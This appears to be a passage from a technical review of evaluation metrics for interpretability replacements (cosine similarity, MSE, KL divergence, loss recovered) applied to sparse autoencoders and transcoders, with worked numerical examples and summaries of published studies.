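Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the 28 layers from least to most important, once by cosine and once by accuracy. They report that the cosine ranking put a layer in the wrong place in 93.8% of cases. This is a strict measure, because any rank other than the exact right one counts as wrong. A random ranking would get 96.4% of the layers wrong on average, since each layer would have a 1 in 28 chance of landing in the right place.

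Three models, ten datasets and 28 layers give 840 cases. The cosine ranking was exactly right in about 52 of them, not many more than the 30 or so expected from random ranking.

The test is also too strict to separate good scores from bad ones. Suppose a score ranks the layers correctly except that it swaps 1st with 2nd, 3rd with 4th, and so on. All 28 ranks are wrong, an error rate of 100%, yet the rank correlation with the true order is 0.99. Many layers cause similar, small losses of accuracy, so their true order is also uncertain.

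Hinostroza and colleagues report a failure rate of 53.6% when they count only substantial errors. How this compares with chance depends on the cutoff for a substantial error. Random ranking puts a layer more than five places from its true rank in 64.5% of cases, and more than seven places from it in 53.6%. The correlations and the layer 16 result are stronger evidence against cosine than either error rate.

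#### The case for cosine

Cosine similarity is faster to measure than accuracy because a single run of the model over the data scores every layer, while accuracy takes one run per layer. Hinostroza and colleagues needed 8.6 minutes on average to prune a quarter of Llama-3-8B by cosine, and 4.6 hours by accuracy.

They also acknowledge that pruning by cosine similarity has worked well when the goal is a generally useful model rather than one for a single task, and their own results support this. The table gives the average accuracy (in percent) of Llama-3-8B on eight benchmarks after they removed a quarter of the model in different ways.

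| How they chose what to remove | Pruned for each task separately | Pruned once for all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Loss of accuracy | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Cosine between a layer's input and output | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Cosine between the model's outputs with and without the layer | 57.6 | 56.2 |
| Divergence between the model's outputs with and without the layer | 57.4 | 55.4 |

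The simple cosine did better than two scores that use the model's final output and need about as much computation as measuring accuracy. Choosing layers by cosine gave about 60% whichever dataset was used, while choosing them by accuracy on C4 alone gave 50.2%. Choosing by accuracy has a built-in advantage in this comparison, because the benchmarks measure accuracy.

A short period of retraining after pruning removes most of the difference between pruning by accuracy and pruning by cosine similarity. With a quarter of the layers removed, models pruned by accuracy scored 60.5% and those pruned by cosine similarity scored 59.6%, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Removing layers at random did almost as well. With half of the layers removed, the gap was larger: pruning by accuracy scored 42.2%, pruning by cosine similarity 31.2%, and random removal 20.5%.

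None of this helps much with a claim of equivalence. A pruning engineer needs to find layers the model can do without on average, and can repair some of the damage by retraining. An interpretability researcher claims that a particular replacement does what the original did, and nobody retrains the model afterwards.

The choice of score can also change what researchers conclude about a model. Gromov and colleagues chose which layers to remove by cosine similarity and found that accuracy on reasoning tasks fell immediately, which suggested that reasoning needs all the layers. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B but chose the layers by accuracy. The model kept over 75% accuracy on HellaSwag, one of those tasks, after losing 22% of its layers. Part of the difference came from the procedure, because Gromov and colleagues removed a run of neighbouring layers at once.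 When Hinostroza and colleagues used cosine similarity but removed layers one by one, accuracy on HellaSwag fell less abruptly.

### The choice of coordinates

The coordinates of a network's hidden vectors are an arbitrary result of training. Suppose one step outputs a vector h and the next multiplies it by a matrix W, giving Wh. If we stretch, rotate or skew h with an invertible matrix D and replace W with WD⁻¹, the next step still gives WD⁻¹Dh = Wh. The network computes the same function, but the angles between its hidden vectors can change.

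Suppose the original component outputs (1, 1), its replacement outputs (1, −1), and the next step multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 3, then adds the results. Now suppose we multiply the first coordinate of both outputs by 10 and reduce its weight in the next step from 2 to 0.2.

| | Original | Replacement | Cosine | Results of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old coordinates | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 5 and −1 |
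| New coordinates | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0.98 | 5 and −1 |

The replacement is equally wrong in both rows, but its cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.98. Normalised MSE computed without subtracting the mean falls from 2 to 0.04, so it has the same weakness.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made changes of this kind in two trained image classifiers. The predictions stayed the same, and the scores behind them changed by only about 0.00001. The cosine between the hidden vectors of two images changed by 0.13 on average in a small network that reads handwritten digits, and by 0.05 in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In both networks, about eight of an image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine stayed the same.

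The amount of freedom depends on the part of the network. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by one matrix, takes a weighted average over tokens, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Any invertible D can go between the two matrices, so cosines between vectors there have no fixed meaning. Inside a ReLU MLP, the only such changes that work for any weights are the weight symmetries described earlier, which reorder neurons or rescale them by positive factors. The residual stream has even less freedom. Its normalisation layers divide by the length of the vector, and stretching some coordinates more than others would change that length in a way no later weights could undo. Rotations preserve length, but they also preserve cosines. A cosine on the residual stream is therefore better defined than one inside an attention head.

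#### The dispute over recommendation models

The best-known result of this kind comes from Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, who analyse recommendation models that give each user and each item a vector and predict the user's interest from the dot product of the two. With one common training objective, stretching a coordinate of all user vectors and shrinking the same coordinate of all item vectors by the same factor changes neither the predictions nor the training loss. The cosines between items therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. When the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one such choice makes the cosine between every two different items zero.

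Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. Three reasonable choices of stretching produced very different maps of which items were similar. A second training objective, which penalises the size of the user vectors and the item vectors separately, gives a single set of cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity.

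Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the training causes the problem. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, stretching a coordinate would change those lengths, so the cosines are no longer arbitrary. This is true for most sets of items, but the proof overlooks special arrangements. For example, two items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine is now 0.5. With many items in varied positions, no such stretch exists.

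The defence doesn't apply to MLPs and attention heads, because no training rule fixes the length of their outputs. Bouhsine concedes that cosine is a problem in deep networks and that rescaling vectors to length 1 after training doesn't solve it.

#### The last step of a language model

In its last step, a language model takes the dot product of its final hidden vector with a stored vector for each token, called the token's unembedding. The results are the tokens' logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Researchers sometimes interpret a high cosine similarity between two unembeddings as evidence that the model treats the two tokens alike.

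*What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026) proves that the cosine between two unembeddings gives no information about the model's probabilities. For any two unembeddings in any softmax model, the cosine can be made either 1 or −1 without changing the probabilities on any input. An earlier version, *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026), traces the problem to shifting the vectors, a different operation from the stretching above. Adding the same vector to all unembeddings changes every logit for a given input by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

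Here is an example with two tokens and a final hidden vector of (3, 1).

| Vector added to both | Unembeddings | Cosine | Logits | Probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 3 and 1 | 88% |
| (1, −2) | (2, −2) and (1, −1) | 1 | 4 and 2 | 88% |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 1 and −1 | 88% |

For this hidden vector, the first logit is larger by 2 in all three models. For any other hidden vector, the gap is also the same in all three, so their probabilities always agree.

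Subtracting the average unembedding from all of them removes this ambiguity, but Nielsen shows that two tokens whose unembeddings have a low cosine can still both be likely on the same input. For example, the unembeddings (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−2, 0) already average zero, and the first two have a cosine of 0. A hidden vector of (5, 0) gives logits of 5, 5 and −10, so the first two tokens each have a probability of almost one half.

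Cosine does carry information in sigmoid classifiers, which decide separately for each label whether it applies, so an image can be both "dog" and "outdoors". Nielsen and Grivas prove that the cosines between all pairs of label vectors determine which combinations of labels the classifier can produce. For example, if two label vectors point in opposite directions, any input that raises one label's score lowers the other's. A softmax model ranks its labels, and the possible rankings depend on the cosines between differences of unembeddings.

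The ordinary cosines between unembeddings don't determine how labels are ranked, because they ignore length. With unembeddings (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the third logit is always the average of the other two, so it can never exceed both. Lengthening the third vector to (2, 2) leaves all the cosines unchanged, but a hidden vector of (1, 1) now gives logits of 2, 2 and 4, so the third label ranks first.

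### Different directions, same effect

It is also a mistake to reject a replacement just because its cosine is low. If the rest of the model uses only the first coordinate of a component's output, then the outputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same effect, even though their cosine is 0. The same is true of (1, 7) and (1, −7), whose cosine is −0.96.

Experiments with steering vectors show something similar in language models. A steering vector is added to a model's hidden state to change its behaviour, such as by making its style more formal. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether the behaviour determines a unique direction. The experiments covered five traits in two models, with the vectors added at middle layers. Adding perturbations at right angles to a steering vector, extracting the vector by another method, and varying the prompts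 all failed to distinguish between directions that had equivalent effects on behaviour. The paper concludes that many geometrically distinct vectors have the same effect, so successful steering does not prove that a vector represents the concept.

Adding a perturbation perpendicular to a steering vector can greatly lower the cosine between the original vector and the new one. The cosine is 0.71 if the perturbation is as long as the steering vector and 0.32 if it is three times as long.

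Orthogonal vectors can also have the same effect. Suppose a behaviour depends only on how far the hidden state moves along one direction d. A vector with a cosine of 0.1 to d must be ten times as long as a vector pointing straight along d to move the state equally far in that direction. The squared cosines between d and any set of mutually orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, and each vector with a cosine of 0.1 contributes 0.1² = 0.01. Up to 100 mutually orthogonal vectors can therefore have the same effect on the behaviour, if the hidden state has at least 100 coordinates.

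The steering experiments are limited evidence about components, because a steering vector is fixed while a component's output varies with its input. The experiments also measured particular traits, and two vectors that make a model equally formal could still differ in their effects on, say, its arithmetic. The experiments do show that two vectors with a low cosine similarity can have an equal effect on the measured behaviour. Two components that output (1, 1) and (1, −1) are not functionally equivalent under any of the definitions given earlier, but a model that uses only the first coordinate computes the same function with either one.

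## Mean squared error and what an average hides

An MSE summarizes thousands of outputs, each with hundreds of coordinates, in one number. Whether that number is low depends on the baseline, the simple alternative it is compared with. Premise 3, that a low average error means a low error on each test input, is false because averaging over inputs can hide a few very large errors. Averaging over directions can also hide errors in the directions that most affect the rest of the model.

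### Three baselines for the same error

Suppose a component receives the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often and outputs 8, 8, 10 and 14. A replacement outputs 9, 7, 11 and 13, so it is off by 1 each time and its MSE is 1. The table compares that error with those of three simple functions.

| Baseline | Baseline's MSE | Replacement's MSE relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 106 | 0.9% |
| Always 10, the average output | 6 | 17% |
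| 10 + x, the best straight line | 1 | 100% |

The replacement appears to be 99% accurate relative to a baseline of zero, and it explains 83% of the variance around the average output. But a straight line has the same MSE, so the score is not evidence that the replacement captures anything nonlinear.

The linear baseline matters most for MLPs. If an MLP were linear, a single matrix could replace it and nobody would need a transcoder. A transcoder is useful for the part of the MLP's output that no linear map can reproduce, so its error should be small compared with that part. The size of that part depends on the test inputs. On the inputs 1 and 3 alone, the line 8 + 2x matches the component exactly. (*How many test inputs are enough* gives the formula for the best linear map.)

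For an SAE, the linear baseline is useless because the original function is the identity, which is linear. A fair baseline for an SAE must have the same limit on active features. An SAE with random directions is one candidate.

### Rare large errors

A replacement with a squared error of 0.1 on every input has the same MSE as one with a squared error of 100 on one input in 1,000 and no error on the rest.

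| Statistic of the squared error | 0.1 on every input | 100 on one input in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 0.1 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 3.2 |
| Maximum | 0.1 | 100 |

The replacement with the rare errors looks better on the median and the 99th percentile. Only the standard deviation and the maximum show the problem. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the mean, standard deviation, and 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each score, and adds the minimum and maximum where relevant. All three percentiles would be 0 for the replacement with the rare errors.

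Mean squared error can hide the loss of a sparse feature. If a feature adds a vector of length m on a fraction p of inputs, and is independent of the other features, a replacement that leaves it out adds about p·m² to its MSE. Omitting a feature of length 10 that occurs once in 1,000 inputs therefore adds only about 0.1, however important the feature is when it occurs. Because learning the feature would reduce the loss so little, a replacement trained on squared error may not learn it.

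Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created vectors with 100 coordinates, each the sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. The most common features appeared in about 6% of the vectors and the rarest in about three in a million. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The SAEs captured almost exclusively the most frequent features. At these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for almost 60% of all activations, so an SAE can miss most of the features and still explain most of the variance.

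In language models, SAEs tend to make their large errors on particular inputs. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that larger SAEs do poorly on mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. They also found that a linear map from the original vector could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. Since these errors aren't random noise, a list of the inputs with the largest errors is more informative than a more precise average.

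### Which directions matter

MSE gives every direction the same weight, but later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. For small errors, we can calculate what the weights should be. Let e be the error in the component's output, p the model's original next-token probabilities, and q the probabilities with the error. The KL divergence measures how far q lies from p:

KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

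It is zero when the probabilities stay the same and positive otherwise. Three steps connect it to e.

1. The error changes the logit of token i by some amount dᵢ. By the softmax formula, qᵢ = pᵢ exp(dᵢ) / Σ pⱼ exp(dⱼ). Substituting this into the KL divergence gives log(Σ pⱼ exp(dⱼ)) − Σ pᵢdᵢ.
2. For small changes, exp(d) is about 1 + d + d²/2, and log(1 + u) is about u − u²/2. The first-order terms cancel, which leaves ½[Σ pᵢdᵢ² − (Σ pᵢdᵢ)²]. The bracket is the variance of the logit changes when each token counts in proportion to its probability.
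3. The logit changes are approximately d = Je. Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the component's output. In matrix form, the variance is dᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)d, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Together, these steps give

KL ≈ ½ eᵀMe, with M = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

The matrix M measures how sensitive the later layers are to each direction. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) give the same matrix for language models and point out that SAE training, which minimises plain squared error, need not preserve distances measured with M. They use this as motivation and do not compute M in their experiments. Swapping p and q changes the KL divergence but not its quadratic term, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes.

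Suppose a component outputs (h₁, h₂) and the model chooses between two tokens with logits 4h₁ + h₂ and h₂. The second coordinate adds the same amount to both logits, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. At the output (0, 0), each token has a probability of 50%, and M has a 4 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere.

| Error e | Squared length | Logit changes | ½ eᵀMe | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
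| (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.4 and 0 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 2 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| (0, 10) | 100 | 10 and 10 | 0 | 0 |

The errors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) have the same length, but only (0.1, 0) changes the prediction. The error (0, 10) doesn't change the prediction either, although its squared length is 10,000 times as large. The formula holds only for small errors, and its approximation is already noticeably too high for (0.5, 0).

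The formula also shows why random errors can be a poor guide to real ones. Suppose a model is equally sensitive to 100 of its 1,000 directions and insensitive to the rest. A random error has on average only a tenth of its squared length in those 100 directions, so an error of the same length that lies entirely within them causes ten times the KL divergence.

In a real model, M is different for every input. Instead of calculating it, researchers usually put the replacement into the model and measure the KL divergence directly, which also works for large errors.

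### SAE errors and random errors

The blog post *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) suggested that SAE errors may do more damage than random errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced vectors in the residual stream of GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, over 2 million tokens, and compared the effect with that of moving the original vectors the same distance in random directions. The SAE errors caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

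Several checks ruled out simple explanations:

- SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, but changing only the length of the original vector to match had almost no effect.
- Random vectors with the same cosine similarity to the original as the SAE reconstruction did about as little damage as those at the same distance. Neither score could therefore account for the gap.
- Errors on many tokens might add up in a harmful way, but the SAE error was still more than twice as damaging when Gurnee changed a single token and measured the prediction there.
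- A few extreme cases did not cause the higher average, because the whole distribution of KL values shifted.

The damage still varied widely from token to token. Gurnee compared the SAE error at each token tested with 500 random errors. Many SAE errors did about as much damage as the random average, and many did far more.

Gurnee offered several possible explanations, including that random directions were a bad baseline. If a model used only half of its dimensions, half of a random error's squared length would fall in the unused dimensions. By the formula above, an error of the same size confined to the used dimensions would be twice as damaging. This effect alone would produce a ratio of 4.5 only if the model used about 22% of its dimensions.

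A commenter on the post suggested that the result might be good news for SAEs. Later layers read particular feature directions, and a random error is nearly perpendicular to all of them. An SAE that had found the right directions but activated them slightly too much or too little would concentrate its errors where the model is sensitive. Gurnee replied that SAE errors should then always be far worse than random ones, but many were not.

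Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested the baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They confirmed the gap between SAE errors and errors in uniformly random directions, then tried two more realistic kinds of error. One was the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, so that they varied most in the same directions. The other was the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the text. Both generally did damage closer to that of the SAE errors, and at layer 6 the difference almost disappeared. The match was worse at some other layers, and they leave the reason open.

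They also corrected an earlier baseline that moved each vector towards another activation. Moving a vector this way partly subtracts the original, which causes extra damage.

Lee and Heimersheim's results remove most of the reason to call SAE errors pathological, at least in GPT-2 small, but MSE is still an unreliable measure of the damage an error does. An SAE error can be typical of errors in the directions the model uses and still do several times as much damage as a random error of the same length. MSE can also overstate the damage. End-to-end SAEs, trained to preserve the model's predictions, generally have a high squared error but a low KL divergence, so ranking SAEs by MSE would put them near the bottom.

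The quadratic formula can also fail for longer errors. As Lee and Heimersheim lengthened an error, the KL divergence stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found such plateaus around activations the model itself produced, but not around artificial ones built from SAE features. An increase in error length that is harmless on the plateau can therefore be damaging beyond it.

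### A lower error from the wrong features

Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, the average number of active features per input. They prefer the SAE with the lower error at a given L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that this method can lead them to reject an SAE with exactly the right features.

The argument needs only two true features, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1). Each SAE also has two features but can use only one per input. The correct SAE has the directions f₁ and f₂. The mixed SAE keeps f₂ but replaces f₁ with the blend 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, rescaled to length 1.

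| Active true features | Share of inputs | Squared error, correct SAE | Squared error, mixed SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ only | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
| f₁ and f₂ | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
| None | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

When both features are active, the correct SAE has to leave one out. The blend captures most of both, but it introduces a smaller error when f₁ appears alone.

In this example, f₂ never occurs without f₁. An SAE with the directions f₁ and f₁ + f₂ would reconstruct every input exactly, and one could argue that these are the right features for such data. But an incorrect SAE can also have a lower error than the correct one when f₂ sometimes occurs alone. Suppose that f₁ alone, f₂ alone and neither feature each account for 20% of inputs, and both together for 40%. The correct SAE still has an average error of 0.4. Replacing f₁ with an equal blend of f₁ and f₂ leaves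 an error of 0.5 when f₁ occurs alone and no error otherwise, so the average is 0.1.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend the result to any number of features at right angles to each other. If some inputs have more active features than the SAE can use, small changes to the correct SAE can lower its MSE. Training therefore moves the SAE away from the correct features even if it starts with them.

Their proof assumes an SAE without bias vectors and predicts that any features that occur together will blend. In their trained SAEs, which did have biases, uncorrelated features did not blend. Positively correlated features blended with a plus sign and negatively correlated ones with a minus sign. The biases can make up for the average contribution of a missing feature, so correlation is probably the only remaining reason for features to blend.

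In a larger experiment with 50 true features, an average of 11 were active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE learned blends of the features and had an MSE of 2.73, while an SAE with the true features and the same L0 had an MSE of 4.88.

The evidence from language models is less direct because nobody knows their true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with different L0 values on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and tested how well small groups of features could identify labelled concepts. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, whereas most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. They also measured how much the SAE's feature directions overlap, which in the artificial data is lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma, the overlap stayed low over a wide range of L0 values, so they recommend using it to rule out clearly wrong values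 rather than to find the exact one.

*SAEBench* describes a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. It isn't necessary when L0 is too low, because the correct SAE then has the worse trade-off. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds mathematically that the gap between reconstructing the vector and reconstructing its features vanishes when the features are extremely sparse.

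Setting L0 correctly does not always solve the problem. In another of Korznikov's experiments, all 3,200 features were equally common and the SAEs had the correct L0 of 20. Three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features. The fourth kind, which keeps exactly the same number of features active on every input, recovered 99.9% of the features. With 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, many combinations of 20 directions probably come close to any given vector, so an SAE can reconstruct the vector well without finding the combination that produced it.

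MSE still correctly measures how close the outputs are. The blended SAE's reconstructions are closer to the original vectors on average, as claim 3 requires, but this doesn't show that its features are the ones the model uses.

### SAEs with random parts

If a good reconstruction doesn't require the right features, an SAE with random features should also score well. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B by fixing parts of an SAE at random values and training the rest. The table shows the variance explained by one common type of SAE with about 160 active features.

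| What training could change | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 |
| Everything, but feature directions had to stay within a cosine of 0.8 of their random start | 0.79 |
| Everything except the feature directions | 0.58 |
| Everything except the weights that decide when each feature activates | 0.60 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. For reconstruction, that conclusion depends on the SAE in the second row, and calling that SAE "random" is an overstatement. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 to some useful direction. Two unrelated directions in a space of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can add a great deal of information within the 0.8 limit. Even so, this SAE leaves 40% more variance unexplained than the fully trained one.

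The trained SAE explains 85% of the variance, while an SAE with completely fixed, random directions explains 58%. Training the directions clearly matters, since the unexplained variance is 2.8 times as high without it. But comparing the trained SAE with the usual baseline, a constant output, overstates the benefit of that training. Learning the directions removes about 64% of the error left by the SAE with random directions.

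The near-random SAE also scored close to the trained one in tests of how easily a language model could describe its features (0.87 against 0.90) and how well they could change specific facts in the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). These results show that the scores can't confirm that features are meaningful, but not that trained SAEs learn meaningless ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe the results as a critique of evaluation methods, not of SAEs. They did not test transcoders.

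Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, cosine similarity and variance explained were similar for the trained and random models. Both scores were often far lower in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

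A likely reason is that text itself has a sparse structure, which even a random network passes on. The SAE may then be reconstructing the random network's vectors quite faithfully, but a high score still doesn't show that the features reflect anything the network learned. But Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while features in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

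Another check is to train the same SAE twice from different random starting points. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that when compute is limited, reconstruction error can appear to have settled while the feature directions from separate runs are barely more alike than those of random dictionaries.

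## Putting the replacement into the model and measuring its output

Premise 4 is that a small error in a component's output causes only a small change in the output of the whole model. Researchers can test this instead of assuming it, by putting the replacement into the model and checking the model's predictions. This substitution test measures the downstream effect directly, while cosine similarity and MSE give only indirect evidence of it. But the scores used to summarise the test can also make a poor replacement look good.

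### The substitution test

For a language model, the test has four steps:

1. Run the original model on a text and record its next-token probabilities p at every position.
2. Run the model on the same text again. At the component under study, feed the replacement the component's input and use the replacement's output instead of the component's.
3. Let the later layers run as usual on the altered vector, and record the new probabilities q.
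4. Compare q with p.

Three measures are commonly used to compare the next-token probabilities of the original model and the model with the replacement. The KL divergence uses the probabilities of all tokens. The change in loss uses only the probability of the token that actually comes next, since the loss at each position is minus the logarithm of that probability. Top-token agreement is the share of positions where both models rank the same token first.

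Suppose the original gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the text continues with A.

| | Probabilities of A, B, C | KL divergence | Change in loss | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement 1 | 40%, 50%, 10% | 0.02 | +0.22 | No |
| Replacement 2 | 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.61 | −0.59 | Yes |

Replacement 2 agrees on the top token and lowers the loss, but it is far too confident, and its KL divergence is 27 times that of replacement 1. Replacement 1 hardly changes the probabilities, but A and B were nearly tied, so a model that always writes its most likely token would now write a different word. Only top-token agreement shows this change directly.

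The change in loss measures how much better or worse the altered model predicts the text, not how closely it matches the original model. Suppose token i comes next with true probability tᵢ, and the original and altered models give it probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ. The expected change in loss is then Σ tᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). The KL divergence is the same sum with pᵢ in place of tᵢ, so the two are equal when the original's probabilities are exactly right. Otherwise they can differ, as accuracy and fidelity can in model extraction. A replacement that corrects some of the original's mistakes lowers the loss but raises the KL divergence. Changes in loss can also cancel, since +0.6 on one token and −0.6 on another average to zero, whereas KL divergences are never negative and so can't cancel.

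All three measures can detect errors that later layers amplify, such as the one in the three-block transformer described earlier. They do not respond to changes of coordinates that leave the network's function intact, or to errors in directions that don't affect the prediction.

Gao and colleagues looked at how well MSE predicts the result of this test. For SAEs of one type with a fixed number of active features, both the KL divergence and the increase in loss followed a clean power law in MSE as the SAEs grew, so a lower MSE meant less damage. The relationship differed between types, and at the same sparsity and MSE, SAEs that keep only the k largest activations raised the loss less than other types did. It also failed to hold in some cases where the researchers changed k after training.

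Like MSE, the output measures are averages and can hide rare failures. They also depend on how much the component matters. If deleting a component raises the loss by 0.01, even a replacement that always outputs zero will raise it by only 0.01. A researcher therefore needs a baseline to show how much damage was possible.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

Loss recovered expresses the result of a substitution test as a share of the damage done by deleting the component:

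loss recovered = (L_zero − L_replacement) / (L_zero − L_original)

Each L is the model's average loss, and L_zero is the loss with a vector of zeros in place of the component's output. A perfect replacement scores 100%, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0%.

An SAE can score high despite noticeably harming the model's predictions if replacing the activations with zeros harms them far more. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, and an SAE that rebuilds its residual stream raises this to 3.4. The geometric mean of the probability the model gives the correct next token then falls by about a third. Replacing the whole residual stream with zeros erases everything the earlier layers computed, and might raise the loss to 12. The SAE therefore recovers 8.6 of the 9 units of loss, for a score of 96%. The same SAE scores much lower with other baselines.

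| Baseline | Loss with the baseline | Loss recovered by the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 12 | 96% |
| The average vector | 6 | 87% |
| An SAE with random feature directions | 3.9 | 56% |

Gao and colleagues made this criticism in 2024 and proposed measuring instead how much pretraining compute (the computation used in a language model's main training run) would produce a model with the same loss. Suppose each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 3.4%. Lowering it from 3.4 to 3.0 then takes about 3.6 doublings, so the model with the SAE that recovered 96% of the loss is only as good as one trained with 8% of the compute.

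"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" (2024) reports the effect of putting a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4 at one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to replacing that layer's activations with zeros, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This result shows how the two measures differ, but it comes from one 2024 SAE and is no guide to current ones.

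Compute-equivalent loss is harder to obtain than loss recovered because it requires the losses of smaller models trained in the same way. OpenAI had these losses for GPT-4, but most outside researchers don't have them for the models they study. Loss also falls slowly as compute grows, so a small uncertainty in loss produces a large uncertainty in the compute estimate. Like any measure based on loss, compute-equivalent loss doesn't show whether the altered model makes the same predictions as the original. A model trained with a tenth of the compute could have the same loss as the altered model but make different mistakes.

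### Replacing many components at once

Researchers who trace a computation through a whole model replace many components at once, and replacements that each score well alone can score poorly together. One reason is that a replacement that comes after another receives inputs that would never occur at that point in the original model.

Take a model with two components that each pass on a number between 0 and 1 unchanged. The first replacement is g₁(x) = 1.1x, and the second is g₂(x) = x + 100·ReLU(x − 1), which is exact for every input up to 1. For an input of 1, the results are:

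| Components replaced | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| First only | 1.1 |
| Second only | 1 |
| Both | 11.1 |

The replacements g₁ and g₂ have errors of 0.1 and 0 when tested separately, but an error of 10.1 when used together, because g₂ receives an input of 1.1 from g₁.

Errors can also build up when every replacement works as well on altered inputs as on the original ones. Suppose each of 16 layers adds an error of length 0.1 to the residual stream.

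| How the errors combine | Length of the total error |
|---|---|
| At right angles to each other, passed on unchanged | 0.4 |
| In the same direction, and each layer shrinks the earlier error by 10% | 0.8 |
| In the same direction, passed on unchanged | 1.6 |
| In the same direction, and each layer stretches the earlier error by 10% | 3.6 |

The error per layer is the same in every row, but the total error varies by a factor of nine. You can't tell from the per-layer scores alone which row applies.

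*DifFRACT* reports both kinds of score for FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates an image from a prompt by removing noise in four steps. Its first 19 blocks each have one MLP for the image and one for the prompt. The researchers trained 32 transcoders, one for each MLP in 16 of these blocks, and left the model's other 41 blocks unchanged. They compared the final latents, the compressed form of the image before decoding, for 512 prompts.

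| What was compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Each image transcoder with its MLP | Normalised MSE of 0.04 to 0.30, mean subtracted |
| Each text transcoder with its MLP | Normalised MSE of 0.001 to 0.011, mean subtracted |
| Final latents, all 32 MLPs replaced | Average cosine of 0.78 and average MSE of 0.48 |

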